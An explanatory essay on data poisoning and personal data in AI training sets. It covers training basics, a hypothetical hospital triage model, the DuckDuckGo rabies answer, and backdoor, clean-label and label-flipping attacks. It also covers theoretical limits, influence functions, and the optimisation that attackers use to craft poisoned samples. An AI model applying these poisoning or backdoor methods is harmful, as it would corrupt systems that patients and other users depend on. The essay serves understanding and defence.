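# Data poisoning, sensitive training data, and the transparency and accountability of AI systems

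## How AI systems learn from data, and where the data comes from

Most current AI systems, including chatbots and image generators, learn their behaviour from examples rather than following rules written by a programmer. During training, a program adjusts the system until its outputs resemble those in a large collection of examples, called the training set. Learning from examples creates two problems. Somebody can add or alter examples to change what the system learns, which is called data poisoning. The training set can also contain personal data, meaning information relating to an identified or identifiable person, which the finished system may later reveal. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) note in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* that companies often do not disclose what they trained their models on, so outsiders can rarely check for either problem.

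### Training as the lowering of an average error

A model is a mathematical function containing a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters. The largest of the six language models in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, has about 379 billion of them. Training sets their values. It needs a measure of how wrong the model is on a single example, called the loss, and it tries to make the average loss over the training set as small as possible:

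$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\bigl(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\bigr)$$

Here θ stands for all the model's parameters and n for the number of examples. Each example pairs an input x_i with a recorded answer y_i. The model's output for that input is f_θ(x_i), and the error, ℓ, grows as the output gets further from the recorded answer. The formula gives the average error over all the examples.

Nobody can solve for the best θ directly, so the training program improves it in small steps. It takes a batch of examples, computes their average loss, and calculates for each parameter whether a slight increase would raise or lower that loss. It then adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and moves on to the next batch.

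For a language model, the input is a stretch of text and the recorded answer is the token (a word or a piece of one) that came next. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. It is about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01, so confident mistakes produce large losses.

The "right" answer here is the one in the training set. The formula does not account for whether that answer is true, who wrote it, or whether the person it describes agreed to its use. The formula is also an average in which each example counts for one part in n, so a few accidental errors may have little effect. The K2-Horizon team relied on a version of this reasoning when they left most of their machine-written pretraining text unverified. They did not check mathematical solutions against reference answers or run the generated code. They argued that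 an error such as 2+2=5 is one mislabelled token in a document whose other tokens are still good examples. That is reasonable for accidental errors, which push the model in many directions, but not necessarily for deliberate ones, which can all push it in the same direction.

### The stages of training and who supplies the data

Developers train a large language model in stages, each starting from the parameters that the previous stage produced. *Pretraining* comes first and takes most of the computing. The model learns to predict the next token across a very broad body of text, and picks up most of its knowledge and general command of language. *Fine-tuning* covers the shorter later stages that shape particular behaviour, usually using example requests with good answers. The largest K2-Horizon model was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens and "mid-trained" on 1.9 trillion more selectively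 chosen tokens, then trained with reinforcement learning (described below) and on about 330 billion tokens of worked demonstrations.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, point out that pretraining, mid-training and fine-tuning on demonstrations all minimise the same loss but use different data. Pretraining counts every token of a document towards the loss, while fine-tuning counts only the tokens of the answer and uses the request as context.

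Training data comes from a mix of sources. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images. The sources include Common Crawl (a public archive of the web), the company's own web crawler, private datasets from third parties, conversations from products such as ChatGPT where users' settings allow it, and text generated by earlier OpenAI models. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, lists similar sources, plus physical texts the company acquired.

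Machine-written text is now a significant part of training data. About 10 trillion tokens of K2-Horizon's pretraining data are synthetic, and much of that came from models in the Qwen and GPT-OSS families. The data used to train those models therefore indirectly affects K2-Horizon too.

In the textbook account of fine-tuning, which *MALBO* (2025) repeats, human labellers write examples of the behaviour that the developer wants. Developers still do some of this. OpenAI, for example, worked with experienced professionals to create data representing real office work. But a developer can also fine-tune a model without any new human writing. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for fine-tuning, draws all of its 9.01 million examples from 17 public datasets and uses the records as their distributors released them.

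In training on human preferences, people compare answers that the model has produced and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the developer then adjusts the language model so that its answers earn higher predicted scores. This is a form of reinforcement learning, which means training on scored attempts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes paying crowd workers, through outside platforms, for this kind of selection. When a correct answer is easy to recognise, a program can do the scoring without human help.

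Song and colleagues show that suitable reinforcement learning methods, like the earlier stages of training, fit the model to a set of examples, although the model generates these examples itself. Suppose a model attempts a problem 16 times and succeeds four times, a pass rate of one quarter. Each success enters the loss with a weight of four (one divided by the pass rate) and each failure with a weight of zero, so the training program fits the model to its own successful answers. Whoever decides what counts as a success, whether a crowd worker or a programmer writing a scoring program, therefore decides what goes into the training set.

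### From an upload to a trained model

Hong and colleagues trace how personal information gets from a website into a model, and name the people who handle it. They study DataComp CommonPool, a public collection of captioned images that researchers released in April 2023.

When a photographer takes a picture of a runner in a town race, the runner is the *data subject*, the person the data is about. The photographer probably owns the copyright. If the photographer's company posts the picture to advertise its work, with the runner's name in the caption, the company is the *uploader*, and the runner may not know about the post. The *site host* maintains the website and sets the terms on which other people's software may copy from it.

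Next comes the *archiver*, who copies the web wholesale. For CommonPool this was Common Crawl, a nonprofit organisation whose archive for November 2026 alone holds 2.2 billion pages. Such an archive is too messy to train on. The *curator* turns it into a dataset, and CommonPool's curators did so in several steps:

- They took web snapshots from 2014 to 2022 and extracted the address of each image together with its "alt text", the short description that websites attach for blind readers. This became the caption.
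- They removed duplicates and downloaded the images, successfully in 16.8 billion cases.
- They ran automatic filters for sexual and toxic material, and a face detector whose results let later users blur the faces.
- They removed images that also appeared in standard tests, which left 12.8 billion pairs of image and caption.

The curators published a table of web addresses and captions, not the images themselves. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing datasets and models, hosts the table as the *distributor*. Anyone who wants the dataset runs a script that fetches each picture from its original address. If the photographer's company has taken the runner's picture down by then, the script cannot fetch it, but copies from earlier downloads survive. By the time Hong and colleagues wrote their paper, people had downloaded the DataComp datasets about 2.2 million times.

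A *developer* then trains a model on the pictures, and a *deployer* puts that model to use, perhaps in a product that the developer did not foresee. The last party is the person about whom the model makes a decision, such as a job applicant whose form it screens. This person may or may not appear in the training data.

One organisation can fill several of these roles, but dividing them also lets each party shift responsibility to another. A person once found their medical records in LAION-5B, CommonPool's predecessor, and asked for their removal. One of the dataset's creators replied that the website was responsible, since the curators "are not hosting any of these images". Hong and colleagues argue that more of the effort should fall at the curator's stage, because curators bring together material from many websites before it spreads to many models.

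Unlike the runner's photograph, some medical records are shared only under strict conditions. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* describes a collection of hospital records that researchers may use only after completing a training course and signing an agreement. They must protect the data, and they must not share it or try to identify the patients.

### Why nobody reads the data

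The K2-Horizon team sorted 7.75 billion web documents, averaging about 870 tokens each. A person reading one document per minute, which is fast, would need about 65,000 years of full-time work to read them all.

In K2-Horizon, three automatic classifiers scored each document for quality, and the highest score decided its tier. A document that one classifier rated highly still ended up near the top even if the other two rated it poorly. The classifiers estimate qualities such as educational value. They do not check facts, and they were not built to detect whether anyone objects to being in the text. K2-Horizon's web pipeline has a separate step to remove personally identifiable information, but it is also automatic.

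People looked only at samples of the data. The team wrote a small tool that displays random documents, and they count using it among their most valuable practices because it exposed many faults in their pipelines. They also found that most of the mathematics problems that had produced the longest reasoning were about whether a large number was prime, though they had expected these to be the hardest problems. Such questions made up 4% of the collection but accounted for 59% to 70% of the answers that exceeded the length limit, depending on the model that wrote them.

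Random samples usually reveal common faults, but a fault in one document out of a million will almost never turn up in a sample of a few hundred. CommonPool's curators warned when they released the dataset that it very probably contained sensitive data, and the audit by Hong and colleagues confirmed that it did.

### A hospital and its 10,000 notes

Both problems can seem remote at web scale, so a smaller example is useful. A hospital downloads a public language model and fine-tunes it on 10,000 notes about past emergency patients, which staff labeled urgent or not urgent at the time. The system then processes each new patient's note and flags the urgent cases. In the formula above, n is 10,000, x_i is a note and y_i is its label. Each note counts for a ten-thousandth of the average, and 1% of the training set is 100 notes.

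The hospital is imaginary, but the project is realistic. *Locally Deployable Small Language Models for Emergency Department Decision Support* (Zhang, Guo and Gong, 2026) explains why a hospital might prefer a small public model to a stronger commercial one. Commercial services usually run in the cloud, so patient data would have to leave the building, whereas a small public model can run on the hospital's own machines. Fine-tuning on only about 1,250 patients raised the share of cases in which the smallest model tested matched the recorded urgency level from 29% to 65%.

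In *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a public model, Qwen2.5-7B, on records from a children's emergency department, where nurses assign each patient one of five urgency levels. Before fine-tuning, the model disagreed with the nurses on 52% of 353 test cases. Training on 10,000 examples reduced this to 36%, and the best version, trained on seven or eight times as many, disagreed on 26%.

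These figures measure agreement with the nurses, who are not always right. Physicians who reviewed the first 100 test cases agreed with the nurse's level in 74. The sample is small, but it suggests that about a quarter of the labels in such a dataset are open to dispute before anyone tampers with it. A few deliberately changed labels would not stand out much among them.

Table: who fills each role for the runner's photograph and for a patient's note

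| Role | The runner's photograph | A note at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Data subject | The runner | The patient |
| Uploader | The photographer's company | The nurse who writes the note |
| Site host | The website's operator | The hospital's records department |
| Archiver | Common Crawl | Nobody |
| Curator | The DataComp researchers | The hospital's data team |
| Distributor | Hugging Face | Nobody; the notes stay inside |
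| Developer | Anyone who trains on CommonPool | The data team, building on the public model's developer |
| Deployer | Whoever puts that model to use | The emergency department |

Reading all 10,000 of the hospital's notes at two minutes each would take one clinician about eight weeks, which is possible but expensive. Aljohani and colleagues had a model condense more than 117,000 records into short summaries for training, and a physician compared 50 of those summaries with the original notes.

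Some of the hospital's data may be false, either because a hurried nurse picked the wrong level or because somebody altered the records so that the system would overlook a certain kind of patient. The data also describes real people, and the model may retain their illnesses and circumstances in a form that others can recover. Fixing one problem does not fix the other. Correcting a note does not stop it from exposing the patient it describes, and replacing it with an invented note protects the patient but can still teach the model something wrong.

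Both worries also apply to the public model that the hospital started from. Its developer assembled the pretraining data long before the hospital was involved, probably from the web, and the hospital may be unable to inspect it. *K2-Horizon* came with its pretraining data, but its developers say this is rare even among models whose parameters are free to download.

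## What counts as data poisoning

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data to change what a model learns. An example is altering a hospital's notes so that a model trained on them overlooks certain patients. A nurse's accidental error doesn't count as poisoning, even if it produces the same label.

Taken literally, this definition is too broad. It includes ordinary fine-tuning, in which a developer deliberately adds new examples to change what the model learns. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), avoids this problem by referring to an "adversary" who inserts or modifies training examples. The definition should therefore also require that the change go against the wishes of whoever is training the model. This condition also excludes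 a common privacy test, in which developers plant artificial, easily recognised records called canaries in a training set to measure how much the finished model leaks.

### Hard cases

Even with that condition, it is not always clear whose wishes count. Suppose a company trains a model to favour its own drugs and then gives the model away. Nobody acted against the developer's wishes, but the company has deceived any hospital that downloads the model. Vassilev and colleagues would call this *model poisoning*, which they define as an attack by someone who controls the model itself and not just some of its data. *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), uses "data poisoning" more broadly, to include cases where an untrusted contractor carries out the training and corrupts the result. The NIST usage is more helpful to the hospital, which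 could check all its own notes and still miss a fault in the downloaded model.

Attacks on data and attacks on parameters are not always easy to separate either. In the TrojNN attack, the attacker takes a trained network, finds a trigger that suits it, and retrains it on outside data containing that trigger. The attack works through training data, but Vassilev and colleagues classify it as model poisoning, presumably because the attacker needs access to the model itself.

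The line between training and use is clear only if training ends before release. Some ChatGPT conversations become training data, so a lie that somebody types into the chatbot today may be used to train a later model. Most documented incidents have also involved systems that keep learning. In all three real-world incidents that Vassilev and colleagues describe, the attackers made their poisoned samples after the model's release and relied on the model being updated.

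The aim is the hardest part to determine. A nurse might later lower the urgency level in the notes of patients who waited too long, so that the delays look acceptable. The change is deliberate and false, and a model trained on those notes may learn to underestimate the urgency of patients like those the hospital failed. But the nurse wanted to deceive an inspector and may not have known that there would be a model, so this is fraud rather than poisoning, although nobody could tell the difference by examining the trained model.

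### Honest errors and skewed samples

Labels are often wrong even when no one has attacked the data. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across ten widely used test sets, which researchers use to measure their models' accuracy. The rate of disputable labels can be much higher in medicine, as the physicians' disagreements with the nurses' triage levels showed. Vassilev and colleagues leave such flaws out of their taxonomy, which covers only attacks.

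*Biased sampling* can mislead a model even when every label is right, because training relies on the examples resembling the cases the model will handle later. If the hospital collects notes only from weekday mornings, the model learns little about the injuries treated on Saturday nights. Someone can also bias a sample deliberately, so the definition of data poisoning does not require false data. A person who slipped a thousand genuine notes about harmless chest pain into the training set, to make the model treat chest pain as less serious, would be poisoning it.

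A model can also produce falsehoods that nobody planted. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines hallucination as confident output that is wrong or unsupported, and traces it to limitations in the training data, the training objective or the way the model generates text. The paper treats hallucination mainly as a reliability problem, since it can happen without an attacker.

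### Attacks on a finished model

Many attacks do not change the training data. An *adversarial example* is an input with small changes, often too small for a person to notice, that cause the model to give a wrong answer. Such changes have caused image classifiers to mistake stop signs for speed limit signs. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to produce something its developer has tried to prevent. Both work without changing the model, but attackers can combine them with poisoning. Li and colleagues mention jailbreaks that start with a little retraining on poisoned data.

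In *prompt injection*, an attacker exploits the fact that a language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, so a sentence in a document can act as an instruction. The injection is *indirect* when the attacker hides that sentence in a web page or email that the model will read for someone else.

The terminology is least helpful for *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which a system searches a collection of documents, copies relevant passages into the model's input and has the model write an answer from them. An attacker who plants a false document in the collection can control the answer to a particular question. Researchers call this "knowledge base poisoning", but Vassilev and colleagues class it as indirect prompt injection because the attacker controls something the model reads while it is running and doesn't alter the training set.

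Table: similar trouble at the hospital, with different causes

| What happens | What it changes | Name |
|---|---|---|
| A hurried nurse records the wrong level | The training set | Honest label error |
| The data team collects only weekday notes | The training set | Biased sampling |
| Someone relabels notes so that the system will miss certain patients | The training set | Data poisoning |
| A patient words a complaint so that the system rates it urgent | One input | Deceptive input |
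| A referral letter contains a hidden order to rate the case urgent | One document the model reads | Indirect prompt injection |
| Someone puts a false guideline into the library that the system searches | The library | Knowledge base poisoning |
| An intruder edits the model file | The parameters | Model poisoning |

### The rabies answer

In June 2026, people who asked the search engine DuckDuckGo whether Donald Trump was dead could get an AI-written summary saying that the president had died of rabies on June 7. The story came from r/poisonai, a group on the discussion site Reddit whose members invent falsehoods for AI models to pick up. *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), an article in the advertising trade publication AdNews, quotes one of the posts, in which Trump catches rabies from a bite by Vice President JD Vance, who has also died, "aged 205".

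Accounts of what went wrong differ. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, blames a mix of hallucination and coordinated attack. AdNews says DuckDuckGo's language model absorbed the story and repeated it. The OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, has data poisoning in its headline but attributes the answer to "poisoned training or input data". Poisoned training data and poisoned input data are different explanations, and the headline is correct only if the training data was corrupted.

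The evidence suggests that the rabies answer came from the input. DuckDuckGo explains on its help pages that Search Assist scans the web for relevant content, generates a short answer from it and links to one or two sources. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026), the rabies answer cited a false article on a site called WKNA49 and an unrelated ABC News report.

The dates also suggest that training was not the cause. The press was reporting the answer by June 25, eighteen days after the supposed death. In that time, somebody would have had to collect the posts, train a model on them and deploy it. This is not impossible for a small update, but it is an implausible explanation when the answer cites the false article. DuckDuckGo said that Search Assist had been "deliberately tricked", and fixed the result. The models that Dellinger lists as behind the company's AI tools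 all come from other developers, so the fix probably did not involve retraining one.

Asking the same model the same question with search switched off would come close to settling whether the false answer came from its training or from a page it had found. If the answer disappears, the model was repeating a page, whereas if it persists, the model has probably learned it. Without that result, the most likely conclusion is that nobody had corrupted the training data behind this answer. The model summarised a false page that the search had just fetched, and did so badly enough to cite an unrelated news report.

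The group may still have been attempting data poisoning. Its posts are on the public web, where crawlers collect training data, so a post that causes errors in a search tool's answers now could also be collected, and a later model could learn the same errors from it. These problems need different remedies. A search company can correct the error by dropping the page from its results, but a model that has learned the error keeps it after the page is gone.

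### Aim, access and labels

Cinà and colleagues sort poisoning attacks by what the attacker wants, and the NIST taxonomy largely follows them.

*General degradation*, which NIST calls availability poisoning, makes the model worse at everything. Someone might scramble the hospital's labels until staff stop trusting the system and switch it off. This kind of poisoning is usually the easiest to notice because the model's ordinary accuracy scores drop.

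*Targeted poisoning* causes errors on a few chosen inputs without affecting the rest. In the hospital, an attacker might want the system to rate one patient's next visit as not urgent. Subpopulation poisoning is a broader version that targets everyone in a group, such as elderly patients with stomach pain. Vassilev and colleagues describe targeted attacks as "notoriously challenging" to defend against.

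A *backdoor* is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase in a note. Unlike most data poisoning, backdoor poisoning requires the attacker to act twice, first by poisoning the training data and later by inserting the trigger into an input. This lets the attacker choose when the model fails, and until then the model can pass every ordinary test.

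Attackers can also use poisoning to get information out of a model, which these three classes do not cover. Vassilev and colleagues cite work in which attackers added poisoned data to make it easier to infer a general fact about the rest of the training set, such as the fraction of records with a sensitive attribute. For generative models, they list backdoors under privacy attacks as well as under attacks on the model's accuracy.

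An attack also depends on what the attacker knows. In a *white-box* attack, the attacker knows the training data, the model's design and how it was trained. Few real attackers know this much, and researchers study this case mainly to understand the worst that could happen. A *black-box* attacker knows little or nothing about the system, and *gray-box* attacks lie in between. An attacker without full knowledge can still train a stand-in model on similar data, design poisoned samples against it, and then use them on the real target. Cinà and colleagues found that most black-box poisoning works this way. They also consider whether the attacker knows which inputs the model will later receive, which earlier work had overlooked. For example, someone who wants the hospital's system to miss one patient needs a fair idea of what that patient's note will contain.

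Attacks also differ in what the attacker can access, especially whether they can change the labels. The crudest method is *label flipping*, in which the attacker changes the labels and leaves the examples as they are. It requires no knowledge of the model, but degrading the whole model may require poisoning a large share of the samples, and a careful reader could spot a heart attack labelled "not urgent". In *clean-label* poisoning, the attacker controls the examples but not the labels, so each sample carries a label that looks correct. This is realistic wherever outsiders supply the material and somebody else labels it. Security companies, for instance, accept suspicious files from anyone and label them with antivirus software. Clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned samples than ordinary ones, and reading through the data is less likely to reveal them.

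The distinction matters less in pretraining on web text, where the label for each example is the next token, so whoever writes the page supplies both.

### From spam filters to backdoors

Spam filters that learn from users' mail were an early target. A typical filter of the early 2000s counted how often each word appeared in mail the user had marked as spam and in mail the user had kept, and used these counts to estimate the probability that a new message was spam. Spammers responded by padding their messages with words common in legitimate mail.

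Much of the early research on padding was about deceptive inputs, because it tested whether a padded message could get past a filter that had already been trained. The programmer John Graham-Cumming reported in 2004 that adding random words almost never worked, with only 0.04% of the modified messages getting through. But padding can also corrupt the filter. When the user marks a padded message as spam, the filter counts its innocent words as evidence of spam and may begin to block legitimate mail containing them.

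Stern, Mason and Shepherd, at Dalhousie University, tested the combination in the same year by adding common English words to the spam they used to train and test a filter. In two tests, the share of flagged messages that were spam fell from 84% to 67% and from 94% to 84%. However, Lowd and Meek found in 2005 that retraining stopped every attack they tried, even when the retraining data included poisoned messages.

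Vassilev and colleagues date the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers misled a program that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. But the Dalhousie experiment, done two years earlier, seems to meet their own definition. In 2008 Nelson and colleagues used the spam trick for sabotage, designing spam full of words from legitimate mail so that the filter would flag too much legitimate mail to be worth using. Attackers later sent millions of emails to try to poison Gmail's spam filter.

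Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations, on Twitter in 2016. Users taught it offensive statements, and the company took it down within about a day. Vassilev and colleagues call Tay the first real-world example of a poisoning attack. That description is fair for chatbots, though spammers arguably poisoned spam filters earlier. Tay's users needed no access to Microsoft's systems and no technical skill, because the product turned whatever they typed into training data.

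Backdoor attacks followed in 2017. In *BadNets*, Gu and colleagues added a small patch, the trigger, to some training images and relabeled them as a class of their choosing. The trained classifier then assigned any image with the patch to that class. Chen and colleagues independently produced a version that blends the trigger into the whole image. Later researchers used physical objects as triggers, including sunglasses and earrings that fooled face recognition systems. Users would notice the damage the spam attacks did to a filter, but a backdoored classifier could keep working normally for everyone except the attacker.

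### Whether intent should matter

The training loss doesn't depend on who wrote a label or why, so a nurse's mistake and a saboteur's edit affect the model in the same way if they produce the same false note. It therefore seems odd to build a whole field around sabotage.

Accidental errors, unlike a saboteur's edits, rarely all push the model in the same direction. A saboteur can also change the samples to get past a filter, so a defence that copes well with random errors may fail against a deliberate attack. This is a good reason to study deliberate attacks separately, but it concerns the pattern of the errors, and errors not aimed at the model can have patterns too, as they did when the nurse hid the long waits.

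An investigator can't always infer intent from the data either. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result by Khaddaj and colleagues that, without some assumption about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature. Suppose one doctor who saw only minor cases always signed notes with the same abbreviation. A model trained on these notes may learn that the abbreviation means "not urgent", and it will then behave as if somebody had planted a trigger.

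People also disagree about intent even when all the facts are public. DuckDuckGo considered the rabies story a deliberate trick. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against r/poisonai because the group was clearly satire. A media researcher at Monash University told AdNews that poisoning is similar in function to brands publishing material to influence AI answers, and that what people call it depends on their perspective. The techniques are similar, but a brand that publishes true claims about its products does less harm than a group that invents a death.

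Intent matters for deciding whom to blame and for judging whether the problem will come back in a new form after a repair, but it matters much less for the repair itself. If a hospital finds that its system overlooks elderly patients with stomach pain, it has to find and correct the notes that caused this, even if nobody seems to have meant any harm.

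## How corrupted data changes what a model learns

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 true blood pressure readings with an average (mean) of 120, and somebody adds ten false readings of 10,000. The total rises from 120,000 to 220,000 and the count to 1,010, so the mean jumps to about 218. The median, the middle value when the readings are sorted, hardly changes, because ten extra values at the top shift the midpoint by only five places, to a nearly identical reading.

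Statisticians describe this difference with the *breakdown point*, the smallest share of false data that can push a result arbitrarily far. The mean's breakdown point is effectively zero, because a single large enough reading can drag it anywhere. The median's is 50%, because the middle value stays within the range of the true readings as long as they are in the majority. No method can do better in general, because once false readings outnumber true ones, it is impossible to tell from the data alone which are which.

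Training a model is somewhat like taking a mean. Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, and its training set is a list of readings y. The θ with the lowest average loss is the mean of the readings if the loss is the squared distance (θ − y)², and the median if the loss is the plain distance |θ − y|. Under the squared loss, a reading's pull on θ grows with its distance from θ, so when θ is 120, a reading of 10,000 pulls nearly a thousand times as hard as a reading of 130. Under the plain distance, both pull equally hard. The choice of loss therefore affects how much damage one bad example can do, and robust training methods make use of this.

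### What no learning method can guarantee

The breakdown point suits a result that can take any value. A triage label is either urgent or not, so a more useful measure for the hospital's model is how often it will be wrong. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li studied this question for the worst possible attacker. In their setting, each training example has a fixed chance of coming from an adversary with unlimited computing power who knows the right answers and the internal state of the learning program.

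No learner can guarantee an error rate below e if the malicious share of the data is e/(1+e) or more. For e = 10%, the limit is 0.1/1.1, or about 9.1%. This has been proved for almost any learning task and any amount of computing. It also holds for any sample size (*Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*), so collecting more data doesn't help if the same share of it is malicious.

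A simplified version of the proof shows where the formula comes from. A hospital has 1,000 honest notes, of which 100 describe elderly patients with stomach pain who really are urgent. An attacker adds 100 similar notes labelled "not urgent". At a second, otherwise identical hospital, such patients really are not urgent, and the attacker adds 100 notes that label them urgent. Both hospitals end up with the same training set, although the right answers are opposite. Whatever a learner concludes from it will be wrong at one of the hospitals, for a tenth of the patients. The attacker supplied 100 of the 1,100 notes, or 9.1%.

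Random mistakes are much easier for a learner to cope with than an attacker's false data, which all push it toward the same error. Kearns and Li cite work by Angluin and Laird showing that, for some kinds of rule, a learner can succeed as long as fewer than half of the labels are flipped at random.

A hospital with 5% poisoned notes may still be unsafe, because the theorem rules out guarantees above the limit but doesn't establish that any particular method succeeds below it. Kearns and Li also prove that a rule that disagrees with as few examples as possible in a large enough sample will have an error rate below e if the malicious share is under e/4, which is 2.5% for a target of 10%. But finding such a rule can take an impractical amount of computing, and ordinary training isn't guaranteed to find it.

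The attacker may also have more control than the theorem assumes. In the Kearns and Li model, the adversary can corrupt only a randomly selected set of examples. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with "nasty noise", where the adversary chooses which examples to corrupt. An attacker with that choice could relabel 50 of the 100 notes about elderly patients, splitting the labels for those patients evenly while corrupting only 5% of the data.

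The theorem's most important limitation is that it concerns average error. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022) points out that the classic work considered only attackers who want to raise the overall error rate, not those who want to cause a mistake on a particular input. If one patient in a thousand has a certain condition, a model that gets all of them wrong loses only a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy. Putting e = 0.1% into the same formula gives a limit of just under 0.1%, or ten notes added to 10,000. Nobody can guarantee that a model will handle a rare group correctly if an attacker can add about as many notes on that group as the hospital has.

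### How far one example moves a model

The hospital could measure a single note's effect on its model by deleting the note, retraining and comparing the results. Doing this for all 10,000 notes would take 10,000 training runs. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapts a tool from statistics to estimate a training example's effect without retraining.

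Let z be a training example (an input with its label), and let ℓ(z, θ) be the loss on it when the parameters are θ. Training on n examples has produced the parameters θ̂, which have the lowest average loss. Training without z would have produced θ̂₋z instead. The *influence function* estimates how much this would change the loss on a test example, z_t:

$$\ell(z_t,\hat\theta_{-z})-\ell(z_t,\hat\theta)\;\approx\;\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla\ell(z_t,\hat\theta)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta)$$

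The gradient, ∇ℓ, is a list with one number per parameter showing how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. The Hessian, H, is a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss curves around θ̂, and H⁻¹ is its inverse. The raised ⊤ means multiplying the two lists on either side of it entry by entry and adding the products.

A training example z has a large influence on a test example when the model fits z badly, when the parameters z affects also matter for the test example, and when changing those parameters barely raises the loss on the other data. A positive result means the model would do worse on the test example without z, and a negative result means it would do better.

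The blood pressure readings can be used to check this method. If the loss for each reading y is half the squared distance, ½(θ − y)², the mean is the θ that minimizes the total loss, and the curvature H is 1. The estimated change in the mean from removing a reading y is then (θ̂ − y)/n. For one of the false readings, this is (218 − 10,000)/1,010, a fall of about 9.7, which matches the actual fall to one decimal place. For all ten false readings, the separate estimates add up to 96.9, while removing them together lowers the mean by 97.8.

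That gap is small, but Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, warn that the simple estimate can be far off for a group of examples, because removing a whole group may change the model a lot. This matters for poisoning because attackers usually plant several examples. The formula also assumes a smooth, bowl-shaped loss with a single lowest point, which neural networks do not have. When Koh and Liang tested it on a small image network that broke this assumption and had not finished training, the estimates still had a correlation of 0.86 with the changes the researchers measured by removing examples and training further.

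Koh and Liang ran an experiment close to the hospital example. They trained a model to predict whether diabetic patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using about 20,000 patients described by 127 features. The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the children who had not, so that three of the remaining four had returned, and a model trained on the remaining data misjudged many of the children in the test set. The model's parameters did not reveal the cause, since 14 other features carried more weight than being a child, but the influence estimates did. For a misjudged child, each of the four children in the training set was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient.

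Every record in that training set was true. Four records out of 20,000 had such a strong effect because almost no others were about young children. If a few false records were added about an equally rare group, there would be just as little other data to counteract them.

### Poisoning as a problem with two levels

An influence estimate starts with an example and predicts its effect. An attacker has the reverse problem of starting with an effect and looking for examples that will cause it. The attacker can choose the data but cannot choose the parameters, because the developer's training program sets those. Researchers write this as one optimisation problem inside another:

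$$\max_{P}\;A\bigl(\hat\theta(P)\bigr)\quad\text{where}\quad \hat\theta(P)=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{n+m}\Bigl[\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(z_i,\theta)+\sum_{j=1}^{m}\ell(p_j,\theta)\Bigr]$$

Here z₁ to zₙ are the clean examples, and P is the set of m poisoned samples, p₁ to pₘ. The inner problem, on the right, is ordinary training. "Arg min" means the θ that minimizes the expression after it, which is the average loss over clean and poisoned data together. The result, θ̂(P), depends on the poison. A measures how well the trained model serves the attacker's goal, and the outer problem is to find the P that maximizes A. To degrade the whole model, A would be the average error on fresh examples. For a targeted attack, A would be the loss on one patient's note. For a backdoor, A would be higher when the model gives wrong answers with the trigger present and right answers without it.

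Poisoned samples are hard to choose because every change to them changes the outcome of training. Testing them one by one would mean retraining the model each time, with no hint about what to try next.

In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) gave an early demonstration that an attacker can calculate how to make a poisoned training point more harmful instead of guessing. A support vector machine separates two classes with a boundary that has the widest possible margin, and only examples near the boundary or on the wrong side of it affect its position. Biggio and colleagues showed that the boundary usually shifts smoothly as a single training point moves, so they could calculate which small movement of a poisoned point would raise the error most, and repeat the calculation until the error stopped rising. This method finds a good attack, but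 not necessarily the best one.

"Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines" reports tests on images of handwritten digits, with classifiers trained on 100 examples to tell 7 from 1, 9 from 8, or 4 from 0. In the runs shown, a single poisoned example raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. Each attack started with a real digit under the wrong label, then used an algorithm to alter the image. The foot of a 7, for example, became straighter, so the digit looked more like a 1. The altered digits did much more damage than the wrong labels alone.

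When one sample in 101 is corrupted, or about 1% of the data, the Kearns and Li formula rules out a guarantee of less than about 1% error for any learner. That limit explains little of the damage, most of which came from the way this classifier learns. However, the training sets were tiny, and the results varied a lot between runs. Biggio and colleagues also assumed that the attacker knew all the training data, which they call generally unrealistic, although an attacker can sometimes use a stand-in dataset instead.

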